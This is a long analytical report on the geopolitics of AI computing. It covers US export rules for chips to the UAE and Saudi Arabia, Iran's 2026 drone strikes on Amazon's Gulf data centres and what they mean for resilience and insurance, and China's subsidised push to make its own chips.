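| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No licence |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No licence |
| G42 and its cloud company Core42 | No licence until 6 April 2027 |
| MGX, a state-backed AI fund | Licence still required, but the department intends a favourable review |
| Everyone else, including other state-owned companies | Licence required |

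To keep their status, G42 and Core42 must either become American companies by the April deadline or apply again. The rule does not define what becoming an American company involves. Other firms can apply to join the list, and the commerce secretary has 30 days to decide. Anthropic is not on the list, nor is CoreWeave, a large American cloud company specialising in AI.

The department expected the rule to save about 50 licence applications a year and $950 in paperwork. The larger benefit is certainty for the companies on the list, although the Commerce Department can remove a company with another rule. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned clients in *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* (2026) that the rule gives less access than headlines had suggested.

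The rule moved the UAE into an export category that includes most NATO members. Washington justified the change by the UAE's alignment, citing decades of cooperation against Iran and its allies, more than $1tn of Emirati investment in the United States and the UAE's "key role" in Operation Epic Fury, the war that began in February 2026. *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) describes exports to the Gulf as stalled before the rule and finds it unclear what the United States got in return.

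The sentence about MGX also drew criticism because of the firm's dealings with World Liberty Financial, a company linked to the Trump family. MGX had paid for a $2bn stake in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance with USD1, a digital token that World Liberty sells for a dollar each. The issuer keeps the interest on the dollars it receives, so at a 4% rate, $2bn would earn it $80m a year. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, attacked the decision and called for Lutnick to testify, according to the CNBC report *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). The Wall Street Journal had reported in January that a company backed by Sheikh Tahnoon, who also chairs MGX, had bought 49% of World Liberty shortly before Trump returned to office.

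Trump said he had not known about the World Liberty deal and that his sons were handling the business. The White House has denied any conflict of interest. The UAE's help in the war would explain the rule without any private favour, but not why the department singled out one investment fund. The controversy makes the rule easier to repeal, because a later administration could present repeal as cleaning up corruption.

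### Who carries the risk

In a typical Gulf deal, a state-backed company provides the land, buildings, power and much of the capital, while American companies rent the computing capacity and run it. G42 is building Stargate UAE, which OpenAI and Oracle are to operate. The rental terms are private, so the table can only show how the parties would probably share any losses.

| Event | Gulf owner | American tenant |
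|---|---|---|
| Washington stops new chips | Keeps buildings and power plants with few other uses | Moves its work elsewhere as the chips age |
| Washington taxes computing abroad | Cuts the rent or loses the tenant | Pays the tax or leaves |
| Demand for AI falls | Collects rent until the leases end | Owes rent until the leases end |
| War damages the site | Loses the buildings | Loses capacity until it finds another site |

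Microsoft has taken on more of the risk itself. It plans to spend $15.2bn in the UAE between 2023 and 2029, including its stake in G42.

Vernon's "obsolescing bargain" works in reverse here, because the host's companies are making the immovable investment and Washington can demand more each time the chips need replacing. G42 has already had to remove its Chinese equipment and now has to become American. The UAE's defence is that American companies want the capacity and its money is useful in the United States. *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization* (2025) linked the November approvals to Emirati investment in American data centres, chip plants and energy.

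Saudi Arabia is more exposed, because the July rule did not cover it and Humain still depends on individual licences. In October 2026 Humain and Nvidia announced plans for about 27,000 processors and up to 84 MW, with the first due before the end of the year. Humain plans a total of more than 6 GW. *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026), a report in the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah, says Humain was seeking an initial $2.5bn from investors in September. At Bernstein's price per megawatt, that would pay for about 63 MW, or about 1% of the planned capacity.

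### Malaysia, India and Pax Silica

Malaysia and India have never received promises like those made to the Gulf states, but they have faced fewer obstacles. Although the Commerce Department's rules still contain a worldwide licence requirement for the most advanced chips, since May 2025 the department has enforced it only for certain groups of countries and for companies based in China and other states under arms embargoes. Neither Malaysia nor India is in those groups.

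| Host | Access to advanced chips after July 2026 | Example | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | Written exemption for listed buyers | Stargate UAE, May 2025 | 1,000 MW of a planned 5,000 |
| Saudi Arabia | Individual licences | Humain and Nvidia, October 2026 | Up to 84 MW |
| Malaysia | Licence rule exists but is not enforced | YTL campus in Johor, with Nvidia, December 2023 | Up to 500 MW |
| India | Licence rule exists but is not enforced | OpenAI and Tata, February 2026 | 100 MW, perhaps 1,000 later |

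Malaysia has attracted data centres through its low prices and its location. The state of Johor lies across a strait from Singapore, which paused new data centres in 2019. The research firm DC Byte counted 1.6 GW of capacity in Johor in 2024, including projects still at the planning stage, compared with about 10 MW in 2021. Some of the demand came from Chinese companies, including TikTok's owner, ByteDance, which planned a $2.1bn AI hub in Malaysia.

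That demand also makes Malaysia vulnerable. In July 2025 Bloomberg reported that the US government had drafted limits on chip sales to Malaysia and Thailand. Within days Malaysia began requiring permits to re-export American AI chips. The department's November 2026 rule against remote use of advanced chips by Chinese companies threatens that demand, even if Malaysian sites can still import all the chips they want. An article in Lawfare also warns that an AI company choosing Singapore or Kuala Lumpur purely on price could lose far more through stolen intellectual property than it saves.

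India has a large domestic market and much less Chinese demand to lose. In October 2025 Google announced a gigawatt-scale hub in Visakhapatnam as part of a $15bn, five-year investment. India's budget of February 2026 offered foreign cloud companies a tax holiday until 2047 on services they sell to customers abroad from Indian data centres. The tax holiday lasts much longer than any American promise about chips, so investors would have stable taxes but could not be sure of getting the computers they need.

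The United States has also tried to organise its partners into groups. In 2022 it proposed a chip alliance with Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, but South Korea hesitated because its companies did so much business in China. In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, a declaration on securing supply chains, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Israel, Britain and Australia were among the first to support it. Qatar and the UAE joined in January 2026, and India in February.

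The declaration does not bind its members or promise them chips. The UAE waited another six months for its exemption, and India's position under the licence rules did not change when it joined. Joining may still help a country ask for better terms, but an investor should give far more weight to a provision in the export regulations.

### The threats of November 2026

Nvidia lost its main advocate in the Gulf when Jensen Huang resigned. In *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk*, Hancock (2026) quotes two specialists who expect existing deals to survive. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute pointed out that the contracts with G42 and Humain rest on agreements between governments. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment expected Nvidia to honour them but to focus more on compliance and make fewer high-profile announcements. Both thought Huang's personal role would be hard to replace. Members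 of Congress also used the turmoil to press for the chip bills.

Trump made a more direct threat at a White House press conference on 20 November, saying that American companies building data centres abroad would face "a tremendous tax". *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he first said he would not allow such projects, then said companies could go ahead but would have to pay. He argued that China would otherwise "take all of them" and said that a proposed site in Finland would not proceed. He gave no rate, start date or list of companies, and admitted that he had not yet told his own officials.

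The choice of Finland counts against the view that alignment protects a country, because Finland is a NATO member and was among the 18 allies that the Biden rule exempted from caps. The threat is also a problem for G42, which has until April to become an American company and would then be an American company building data centres abroad.

Congress would normally have to pass a new tax, but the administration could get a similar result by taking a company off the UAE list. The threat may therefore deter projects even if no tax follows. Epoch AI puts the yearly cost of a one-gigawatt site at about $8.5bn. A tax of 10% of that cost would be about $850m a year, more than three times the electricity saving in the earlier example. A company that has not started building could sensibly wait a few months to see whether the White House writes a rule.

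MEED's *Trump tax threat clouds Gulf data centre outlook* (2026) described Trump's threat to tax American companies that build data centres abroad as a new risk to $153bn of planned projects in the region. *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* (Essaid, 2026), in the Emirati newspaper The National, suggested that the tax could give an advantage to Gulf technology companies, which would not owe it. That advantage is limited because they still need American chips. A tax on companies that build abroad might not apply to those that only rent, which would shift more of the ownership and risk to Gulf funds.

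Stopping US companies from building data centres abroad would not give them sites at home. Daly and Cooper (2026) report in *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries* that American communities are turning against data centres, and that anger over them helped Democrats in the midterm elections. Trump urged towns to accept the projects and "make them pay you". The day before, the Senate had passed a bill to speed up permits for power plants and transmission lines, but the House still had to approve it.

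### Locking hosts in or giving capacity away

Supporters of the Gulf deals argue that the deals tie the region to American technology. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) calls the policy "compute diplomacy". G42 is the best evidence for the supporters' argument, since it gave up Chinese equipment to get American chips. The chips also have a short life, so a host country has to keep buying new ones from Nvidia and its rivals.

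The claim that the Gulf would otherwise have gone to China is weaker. In June 2025 the Commerce Department's Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year and that China would use most of them. The UAE's reported quota was 500,000 much better chips a year. China could offer software and cheaper services, but it could not have supplied enough chips for a 5 GW campus. China's chipmaking capacity will grow, so the claim may be stronger for the 2030s than it was for 2025.

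Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025) argue against this in *Don't Offshore American AI to the Middle East*, because America escaped its dependence on the region's oil and should not come to depend on it for AI. The capacity involved is modest so far. The whole Abu Dhabi campus will take years to finish and equals less than four months of American construction at the pace Bernstein expects for 2026. But a single 1 GW cluster is large enough to matter a great deal to one AI developer. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) therefore asks which work can go to which country, and on what conditions. Answering customers' questions in Abu Dhabi is less risky than training a company's most advanced model there.

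Whether a foreign site takes capacity from America depends on what is in short supply. If chips are scarce, each one installed in Abu Dhabi is one that an American data centre did not get. If power and permits are scarce in America, the chips would otherwise have sat in storage, and the foreign site adds to total capacity. Both conditions held in 2026, when chip packaging was short and some equipment was still waiting for a building. The tighter the power supply in America, the stronger the case for foreign sites. The UAE also promised to invest in America in return, which would answer much of the objection about lost capacity if the investment arrives. Matching the full campus would cost the UAE almost another $200bn, and so far, as with TSMC's investment, this is only a pledge.

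CNAS (2025) recommended working with the UAE and Saudi Arabia under safeguards that stop them from overtaking the United States in computing power. The strongest safeguard is Washington's ability to refuse replacement chips, which the July rule weakened for the companies on the list. It will weaken further as American companies move more work to the Gulf. If OpenAI and Microsoft come to rely on Abu Dhabi, a refusal would hurt them as well as the UAE, so Washington would be less likely to refuse, and Emirati officials will know this.

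## Data centres as targets in war

A host country's alignment can also draw its data centres into a war. In early March 2026, days after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the UAE and Bahrain. No military action had previously disrupted the services of a major American technology company, according to Soliman (2026) in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans*. Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, reports that analysts believe nobody had deliberately bombed data centres from the air before. This may be an overstatement, because Soliman writes that Russia and Ukraine both treated data centres as targets from the start of their war.

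### Three damaged sites

Drones directly struck two Amazon facilities in the UAE, and another landed near a facility in Bahrain and damaged it, according to an Amazon status post reproduced in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water from firefighting did more harm. The first failure occurred in the UAE on 1 March at 4:51 a.m. Pacific time, and a site in Bahrain lost power the next morning. Amazon first described the UAE failure as a local power problem, according to a status log by the networking company Alkira, *Issues with AWS services in the ME-CENTRAL-1 Region* (2026). It reported the drone strikes about a day and a half after the first failure.

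The failures affected the basic services of Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS): rented computers, file storage, databases and the tools customers use to manage them. Amazon confirmed that the strikes had disrupted roughly 60 services, according to The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*. Banks, payment systems and delivery apps across the region had outages.

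On 2 March Amazon first expected recovery in Bahrain to take "many hours", then at least a day. By the next day it gave no estimate. On 30 April it still listed 37 services in the UAE as disrupted, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). Tanna reported for Reuters that Amazon had stopped billing customers in both countries. By then a second group of sites in Bahrain had failed, taking Amazon's whole operation there offline.

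Amazon announced on 15 September that some customer data was permanently lost (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*). It could not recover data that customers had kept only in one of its three groups of sites in the UAE, or data they had kept only in Bahrain. Amazon is replacing equipment in the UAE and plans its next update on Bahrain in early 2027.

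### Why nearby copies were not enough

Amazon divides its cloud into regions, each with at least three availability zones. According to Chan (2026), in *Iran’s revenge*, a zone is a group of data centres with its own power supply, some distance from the other zones but within 100 km of them. Many services keep copies of data in several zones, so a fire or power cut in one zone leaves the others running.

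Short distances between data centre zones make it practical to keep identical copies of data in each. A signal travels 100 km and back in about a millisecond, so a database can wait for a second zone to confirm every change without users noticing. With a copy 5,000 km away, the wait would be 50 milliseconds, which would badly slow a payment system that makes many changes in a row. But zones 100 km apart are also within reach of the same attacker.

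The three-zone design works well when failures are independent. If each zone has a one in 1,000 chance of being down on any given day, and the failures are unrelated, two of the three will be down together about once in 900 years. In a war, an attacker can disable two zones in one night. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that the loss of two UAE zones at once broke the standard recovery plans, which assume that only one will fail. In its notice on Bahrain, which appears in Sentivel's *Service disruption*, Amazon also said that the damage went beyond what its services "are designed to withstand".

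Designing a region to survive the loss of two zones is expensive. If customers need 100 units of computing, three zones of 50 units each can survive the loss of any one. To survive the loss of any two, each zone needs the full 100, which doubles the equipment. Keeping a copy of the data on another continent, a few minutes out of date, is cheaper. Customers are responsible for making these copies, and Amazon urged them to do so from the first days.

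That advice was useful for only a few weeks. Customers in Bahrain could copy their data out while two of the zones still worked. By early May, MongoDB's *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026), the status log of a database company whose service runs on Amazon's computers, recorded that workloads there could not run, move or restore from a backup. In September Amazon said most customers in the two countries had re-established their operations elsewhere (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*).

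AI data centres have a different weakness, because a company can easily copy a trained model's files abroad but cannot copy the computing power. Chips that train one model together exchange results constantly, so developers put as many as they can on one campus. A spare campus would cost as much as the first, and no company will leave one idle while chips are scarce. A successful strike on an AI campus would therefore deprive its users of computing capacity for many months, even if they lost no data.

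### Alignment brought chips and drones

The UAE's alignment with the United States secured its chips and also brings American troops and missile defences. But Iran fired at Gulf states because they host American forces, and its Revolutionary Guard said it had struck Amazon for supporting the US military. Iran's Fars news agency said the attack on Bahrain was meant to identify the role of data centres in military and intelligence work.

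The accusation had some basis. The US military runs some of its work on AWS, including some intelligence tasks that use Anthropic's AI model Claude. Amazon declined to comment on the Iranian claim, and it is unclear whether any military work ran in Bahrain or whether the strikes interrupted it. Iran also had reason to present an attack on civilian services as a military one.

The choice of targets suggests that Iran was aiming at Amazon. Semafor's *The risk-off sentiment in Gulf data centers may be overblown* (2026) reports that only a handful of the Gulf's 233 data centres, as counted by the research firm DC Byte, had suffered any effects by 19 March. Even if Amazon ran 20 of them, three sites hit at random would all be Amazon's only about once in 1,800 times. Other owners may have kept quiet about damage, which would weaken the inference. The evidence also doesn't show whether Iran chose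 the sites for their owner's nationality or for their host countries' alignment, since Amazon is American and all three sites were in countries with American bases.

Stargate UAE, in Abu Dhabi, has the same two features. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that named it as a possible target and included a map. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, confirmed that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran has attacked. The base's air defences may help protect the campus, but drones that miss the base could hit the campus, much as a near miss damaged Amazon's site in Bahrain.

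A host country could reduce the danger by keeping military computing away from commercial sites. Soliman notes that the status of a data centre used for both is unclear under the laws of war, which gives an attacker an argument for hitting it. The UAE is considering putting its most sensitive data, including the military's, inside mountains. Separation will help only if the enemy knows about it and cares whether a site has a military use. Iran also hit a luxury hotel in Dubai, so it was not limiting its attacks to such sites.

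### Whether air defences can protect a campus

Soliman argues that defending AI data centres is "eminently feasible". He counts 5,208 Iranian drones up to 6 May, of which 253 hit something, so the defences stopped about 95%. They also stopped about 93% of 2,201 ballistic missiles. These rates are averages over thousands of attacks, but a campus owner needs to know the chance that a single raid will damage the site.

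If the defences stop each drone independently with probability 0.95, the chance that at least one of n drones gets through is:

1 − 0.95ⁿ

If defences have a 95% chance of stopping each drone, the chance that at least one of 20 gets through is 64%. To cut that chance to 10%, they would have to stop about 99.5% of drones. Amazon's experience shows that a few hits are enough to cause losses. Its March statement accounts for only three of the 253 impacts.

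Drones in the same raid face the same radar, jamming and crews, so they tend to succeed or fail together, which may make it less likely that any get through. If the defences stop 99% of drones in nine raids out of ten but only 59% in the tenth, they still stop 95% on average. The chance that a raid of 20 gets at least one drone through is then 26%, compared with 64% if each drone's outcome were independent. But when the defences do fail, about eight drones hit, compared with an average of one across all raids.

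Defences may also stop a smaller share of drones in a concentrated raid than the national average. Twenty drones that arrive together can overwhelm a battery that would easily stop them one at a time, and interceptors run out. The average probably also includes many drones aimed at well-defended bases, which would raise it. If the defences around a data centre had only an 80% chance of stopping each drone in a raid of 20, at least one would get through about 99% of the time. Iran's cheapest drones cost a tiny fraction of what a campus does, so Iran can afford to send more than 20.

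An attack can shut down a data centre without destroying its computers, because they depend on cooling units, generators and turbines that stand in the open. Kahn quotes Carnegie's Sam Winter-Levy as saying that destroying some of the chillers can take a site fully offline. Fences, guards and cameras protect a site against intruders but not against drones.

Soliman writes that Gulf states could either put dedicated air defences around each large cluster or treat data centres like hospitals and power grids and rely on the national system. He thinks protecting a whole country may cost more and leave more gaps. The choice should depend on size, since a 5 GW campus might justify its own air-defence battery, but a 50 MW site that serves local businesses hardly would.

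The UAE is revising its plans for the 5 GW campus. Reuters' sources expect the rest of it to become a network of sites across the country, perhaps with some underground. The redesign includes interceptors and jamming equipment, and probably blast-resistant concrete and extra power and cooling. G42 says work is progressing as planned and that it continuously reviews the details.

If the campus were split equally across five sites, a single hit could stop at most a fifth of the capacity. The expected number of hits would stay the same. If one drone in twenty gets through, twenty drones produce one hit on average, whether they all attack one site or four attack each of five. However, each site would need its own defences, and a developer would find it harder to train one model on all the chips.

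Building underground costs more than $2,000 per square foot in the United States, according to Semafor. If a 1 GW site needs 3.5 million square feet, building it underground would cost at least $7bn, nearly a quarter of the $30bn cost that Reuters reports for Stargate UAE. The site would still have to release a gigawatt of heat into the air, so some of the cooling equipment would stay exposed.

### Who pays for war damage

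An owner has to buy separate war cover or bear any war losses itself. Specialist insurers sell such cover for property on land, but a $30bn campus is a very large risk for them. Their prices are generally private, but a rough calculation can still show how much the risk of war damage matters.

The fair yearly premium for insuring a site against total loss is the chance of losing it that year multiplied by its value. For Stargate UAE, a 1% yearly chance implies a premium of $300m, more than the $260m a year that cheaper electricity saved in the earlier one-gigawatt example. Those savings would cover the premium only if the chance were below about 0.9%.

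The chance of a data centre being destroyed in war is hard to estimate. If a war like this one came every ten years and destroyed three of the Gulf's 233 data centres each time, the average site would face a 0.13% chance of destruction each year, and the fair yearly premium for a $30bn campus would be about $39m. Stargate UAE may face a higher risk because Iran has named it as a target. If each war gave that campus a one in ten chance of total loss, the fair premium would be $300m a year. Insurers would charge more than the fair premium because one war could damage many Gulf sites at once, so insurers could not spread the losses across the region.

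On the same figures, dedicated interceptors that cut the yearly chance of loss from 1% to 0.5% would be worth $150m a year for each gigawatt they protect. That would justify spending up to $750m a year to defend a single 5 GW campus, but only $150m a year for each of five separate 1 GW sites. The UAE's plan to spread out its data centres therefore makes each gigawatt more expensive to defend.

Amazon could absorb its losses more easily than most data centre owners. It plans to spend $220bn on capital projects in 2026, so a few damaged buildings and some months without Gulf revenue are small by comparison. Its shares rose after the attacks, partly because analysts expected customers to pay for extra copies of their data. Customers who had kept no copy abroad lost their data permanently. In Abu Dhabi, state-backed companies own the buildings, so the Emirati state would in effect bear the cost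 of any damage to the campus.

### Projects that continued, waited or moved

| Project | What its backers did after the strikes |
|---|---|
| Brookfield and the Qatar Investment Authority, $20bn data-centre venture | Brookfield had confirmed by 22 May that it would go ahead |
| Humain, Saudi Arabia | Said in early September that its plans were on schedule |
| Stargate UAE, first 200 MW | Work continued, and builders had finished two buildings by 8 December |
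| Rest of the 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi | Under revision by 11 September, probably to spread across the UAE |
| Amazon, UAE | Replacing damaged equipment, with no date for full service |
| Amazon, Bahrain | Offline, with the next update due in early 2027 |

American cloud companies mostly said little. Soliman wrote in May that some were waiting to see how the war ended, and that people in the industry thought projects could restart quickly once the outlook was clearer. Option theory predicts such waiting when useful news should arrive soon. Gulf governments had less reason to wait because they count benefits beyond the rent. Al-Eqtisadiah reported that builders in Abu Dhabi carried on after taking steps to protect workers at the height of the war.

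Amazon's customers shifted work to other regions, and one private equity manager told Semafor in March that interest in European data centres was higher than expected. G42 had been spreading its risk well before the war. It has built four times as much computing capacity in the United States as in the UAE, and has plans in France, Italy and Kazakhstan.

Stargate UAE is close to its original schedule. In June, its backers expected the first phase to operate before the end of the year, according to TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026). In December, Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reported that the first two buildings were entering commissioning, the testing before normal use, and that work on the next phase was starting. The first computing may therefore slip into 2027. Nagraj's *UAE–US AI Campus* (2026) adds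 that the developer was also about to deliver a 100 MW AI data centre in Ajman, another emirate.

Soliman thinks the strikes did not change the case for building in the Gulf, which has long-term state funding, cheap energy and a location close to users in South Asia and East Africa. He compares it with Taiwan and South Korea, which built strong industries under threat. But he chose only countries that succeeded. Their factories also belonged mostly to domestic companies with no other home country, while the Gulf needs foreign tenants, who can leave.

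His argument about location is weaker than it looks. A signal's round trip to South Asia takes 25–40 milliseconds from the Gulf and 150–200 from the eastern United States. That difference matters little for chatbots, and a company that needs faster responses in India can build there. The Gulf's connections are also vulnerable, because seventeen submarine cables run through the Red Sea, where the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen allied with Iran, had renewed their threats. If the cables were cut, an undamaged data centre could still lose its connection to customers.

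Others expect lasting damage. Daniel Benaim, a former American official responsible for the Arabian Peninsula, called the war an "economic earthquake" for states that had promoted themselves as safe havens. Winter-Levy expects attacks on data centres to become more common as AI becomes more important, including outside the Middle East. If he is right, the Gulf's disadvantage will shrink, because every host country near a possible war will have to pay for protection.

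So far the war seems to have made Gulf data centres more expensive without stopping them. The two finished buildings in Abu Dhabi are only weak evidence of confidence, because construction had begun in 2025 and stopping would have wasted most of the money already spent. The computers cost more than the buildings, and their owners can still send them elsewhere. How quickly the American partners fill the buildings with new chips will be better evidence of how companies judge the risk. So will Amazon's decision on whether to rebuild in Bahrain, where it would be spending its own money in a place Iran has already attacked.

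## Building at home to avoid dependence

Amazon's Gulf customers could protect their data by keeping a copy in another country. Similarly, a government that fears losing its imported chips can spread its orders among several friendly suppliers, or it can pay more for domestic capacity that no foreign state can switch off.

Suppose a country buys chips from three others, each with a 3% chance of stopping supply in any year. If the stoppages are unrelated, all three will stop in the same year about once in 37,000 years. If all three follow the same ally's export rules and so stop together, it will happen about once in 33 years. Buying from several countries therefore protects well against fires, strikes and local wars, but poorly against restrictions by a group of aligned states.

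Making all those chips at home for 30% more would cost an extra $15bn a year. At a 3% yearly chance of a cut-off, the extra spending is worthwhile only if losing the imports would cost the country more than $500bn. Making just the most important tenth would cost an extra $1.5bn a year, and would be worthwhile if those chips prevented $50bn of losses in a cut-off.

China gains little from spreading its orders across suppliers, because the United States, the Netherlands, Japan and Taiwan all restrict what it can buy. Japan and Europe mainly fear a war that stops Taiwan's fabs, so a TSMC plant at home helps them even though a foreign company owns it. A domestic fab that needs foreign machines, parts or engineers only partly reduces dependence, because other governments still have some control over it.

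### China's money and its pressure on buyers

China set up a national chip investment fund, known as the Big Fund, in 2014. It buys stakes in chip companies instead of giving them grants, so the state shares in their profits and losses. The first round raised 139bn yuan, and the second raised 204bn in 2019. The third, registered in May 2024, has 344bn yuan ($47bn), according to *Intelligence Portal*, a website that tracks the industry.

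In June 2026 the Big Fund became the third-largest shareholder in SMIC, China's biggest contract chipmaker (Cao, 2026, *China's Big Fund becomes SMIC's third-largest shareholder after record buyout*). Local governments also invest. Before going public, the memory maker CXMT relied mainly on money from the Big Fund, other financial institutions and the governments of Hefei and Anhui, the city and province where it developed, according to TrendForce.

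Beijing also wants money from investors who can wait for returns. China Life, a state insurer, is putting almost 5bn yuan into a new chip fund (Li, 2026, *China Life commits US$700M to semiconductor fund under Beijing's patient capital strategy*). A group of chip companies launched another fund, worth 3.9bn yuan, which *China tech bets its chips on a US$577 million fund* (Cao, 2026) linked to tightening American controls. Together the two sums equal less than 3% of the third Big Fund.

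The stock market may soon matter more for funding Chinese chipmakers. CXMT, which makes memory chips, expected to raise 57.9bn yuan ($8.1bn) by selling shares in July, according to China Daily's *Chinese chipmaker sets Shanghai IPO price* (2026). The shares then rose 466% on their first day of trading, so private investors were willing to pay far more for them than the company had asked.

Funding alone does not guarantee customers for Chinese suppliers, so officials also put pressure on buyers. In December 2025 Reuters reported that chipmakers seeking approval for new capacity had to show that at least half of their machines would be Chinese. Officials relaxed this for advanced lines, where Chinese tools were often not good enough. A month earlier, Reuters had reported a ban on foreign AI chips in data centres with state funding. Morningstar, an investment research firm, expects officials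 next to require Chinese internet companies to buy some of their memory from CXMT, while still allowing them to buy from foreign suppliers.

The limits on Nvidia's chips are the most expensive part of this policy. In the summer of 2026 Beijing began to admit a few H200s. *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) described this as a temporary way to ease a shortage of chips for training AI models. ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August under case-by-case import licences. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that they had to keep most of their American-approved allowance, up to 100,000 chips each, outside the mainland. The American rule of November 2026 against remote use now threatens their access to the chips they keep abroad.

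By early November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Chinese import approval, according to *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. Their combined computing power is about two-thirds that of all the AI chips Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. An eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6m yuan on the mainland in October, about three times the price a year before. Self-supply therefore makes computing scarce and expensive for Chinese AI companies, a cost that subsidy totals do not include.

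The 600,000 figure comes from two anonymous sources and may be too high. Nvidia sold China $2.4bn of licensed chips from this family in the quarter to October, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). At an assumed $25,000 each, that is fewer than 100,000 chips. Nvidia may have sold the rest earlier, or buyers may not yet have paid for them.

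Chinese companies would buy more if they could. AsiaOne reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million units of a weaker Nvidia card that American rules allow. The orders were worth over $35bn, about three-quarters the size of the third Big Fund.

### SMIC, Huawei and CXMT in 2026

SMIC makes China's most advanced chips in what the industry calls the 7-nanometre class, several generations behind TSMC. Because it cannot buy extreme ultraviolet machines, it has to print the finest layers in several passes, which takes longer and raises the risk of defects. According to Tom's Hardware, JP Morgan estimates that SMIC needs about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Huawei AI chip, compared with about three at TSMC for similar nodes.

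SMIC's business is nevertheless strong. James (2026), in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*, reports that it used 93.7% of its capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and was raising its prices, and argues that American sanctions have given it a captive market. Its third-quarter sales were a record $3.19bn, 90.8% of them in China, according to Ma (2026) in the state-run Global Times (*SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*); TSMC's quarterly sales are more than twelve times as large.

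Most of SMIC's success is with older chips. Hsiao (2026), in *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one*, finds that Chinese fabs can now fill their production lines and make money on mature nodes, but still lag at the leading edge. Lee (2026), in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*, reports that a Huawei phone processor made on N+3, SMIC's newest process, was denser than its predecessors but much less efficient than foreign rivals. N+3 fits about 113 million transistors per square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for Rubin.

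SMIC does not publish its yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. A simple model shows why it matters more for AI chips than for phones. If defects fall at random with density D, the yield of a chip of area A is:

Y = e^(−D × A)

Epoch AI assumes a 70% yield for a phone chip of 137 square millimetres. At the same defect density, an 800-square-millimetre chip would have a yield of 12%. Huawei's main AI chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, used two pieces of silicon of about 665 square millimetres each, which would have a yield of 18% in this model. Its successor, the Ascend 950, uses two of about 400 square millimetres each, which would have a yield of 35%. The smaller pieces would give Huawei about twice as much working silicon from each wafer.

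Huawei is also building its own fabs. According to *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis, it has bought more than $9bn of chipmaking machines, some of them in order to copy them. It also set up a toolmaker, SiCarrier, which has raised $2.8bn.

CXMT is growing faster than either. It can process about 320,000 wafers of DRAM a month and plans to reach 420,000 by 2027, according to Counterpoint Research. Its capacity is still about a sixth of the combined capacity of Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. It makes good ordinary memory, but AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM). SemiAnalysis estimates CXMT's yield on one current type of HBM at about 25%.

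Beijing wants CXMT to make HBM, but the company's shareholders may not. Tom's Hardware found no HBM project in CXMT's share prospectus, which lists three projects for ordinary DRAM and leaves about 28bn yuan as working capital. A wafer of ordinary DRAM holds more than three times as much memory as a wafer of HBM, and the AI boom has raised the price of ordinary DRAM too. The state may have to pay CXMT to make HBM, the less profitable product, or order it to do so.

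### Steps that still need foreign machines

Lithography machines are the hardest chipmaking tools for China to replace. Epoch AI does not expect a usable Chinese extreme ultraviolet machine until after 2030. SMIC relies on ASML's older machines, which ASML could still sell to some SMIC sites in 2025. Patel and colleagues say these machines can make 7-nanometre-class chips. Hsiao says high-end measuring tools, which find defects before they spoil a wafer, are also hard to replace.

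Memory and packaging also depend on foreign tools, though the controls on those tools are looser. HBM makers stack several memory chips and connect them with vertical metal channels. The next table is based on Epoch AI's survey of the tools for stacking chips.

| Step | Main foreign makers | Under export controls? |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting vertical channels | Lam Research (US), Tokyo Electron (Japan) | American machines only |
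| Filling the channels with metal | Applied Materials and Lam Research (US), Tokyo Electron | Yes |
| Grinding wafers thin | Disco and Accretech (Japan) | Limited |
| Bonding two whole wafers | EV Group (Austria) | No |
| Bonding single chips onto a wafer | Besi (Netherlands), Applied Materials | No |

Export controls can also be looser in practice than on paper. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues reported that CXMT could still buy advanced machines for the vertical channels from Japanese suppliers. Japan and the Netherlands often followed American rules months later, if at all, and Chinese companies used the gap to order years' worth of equipment.

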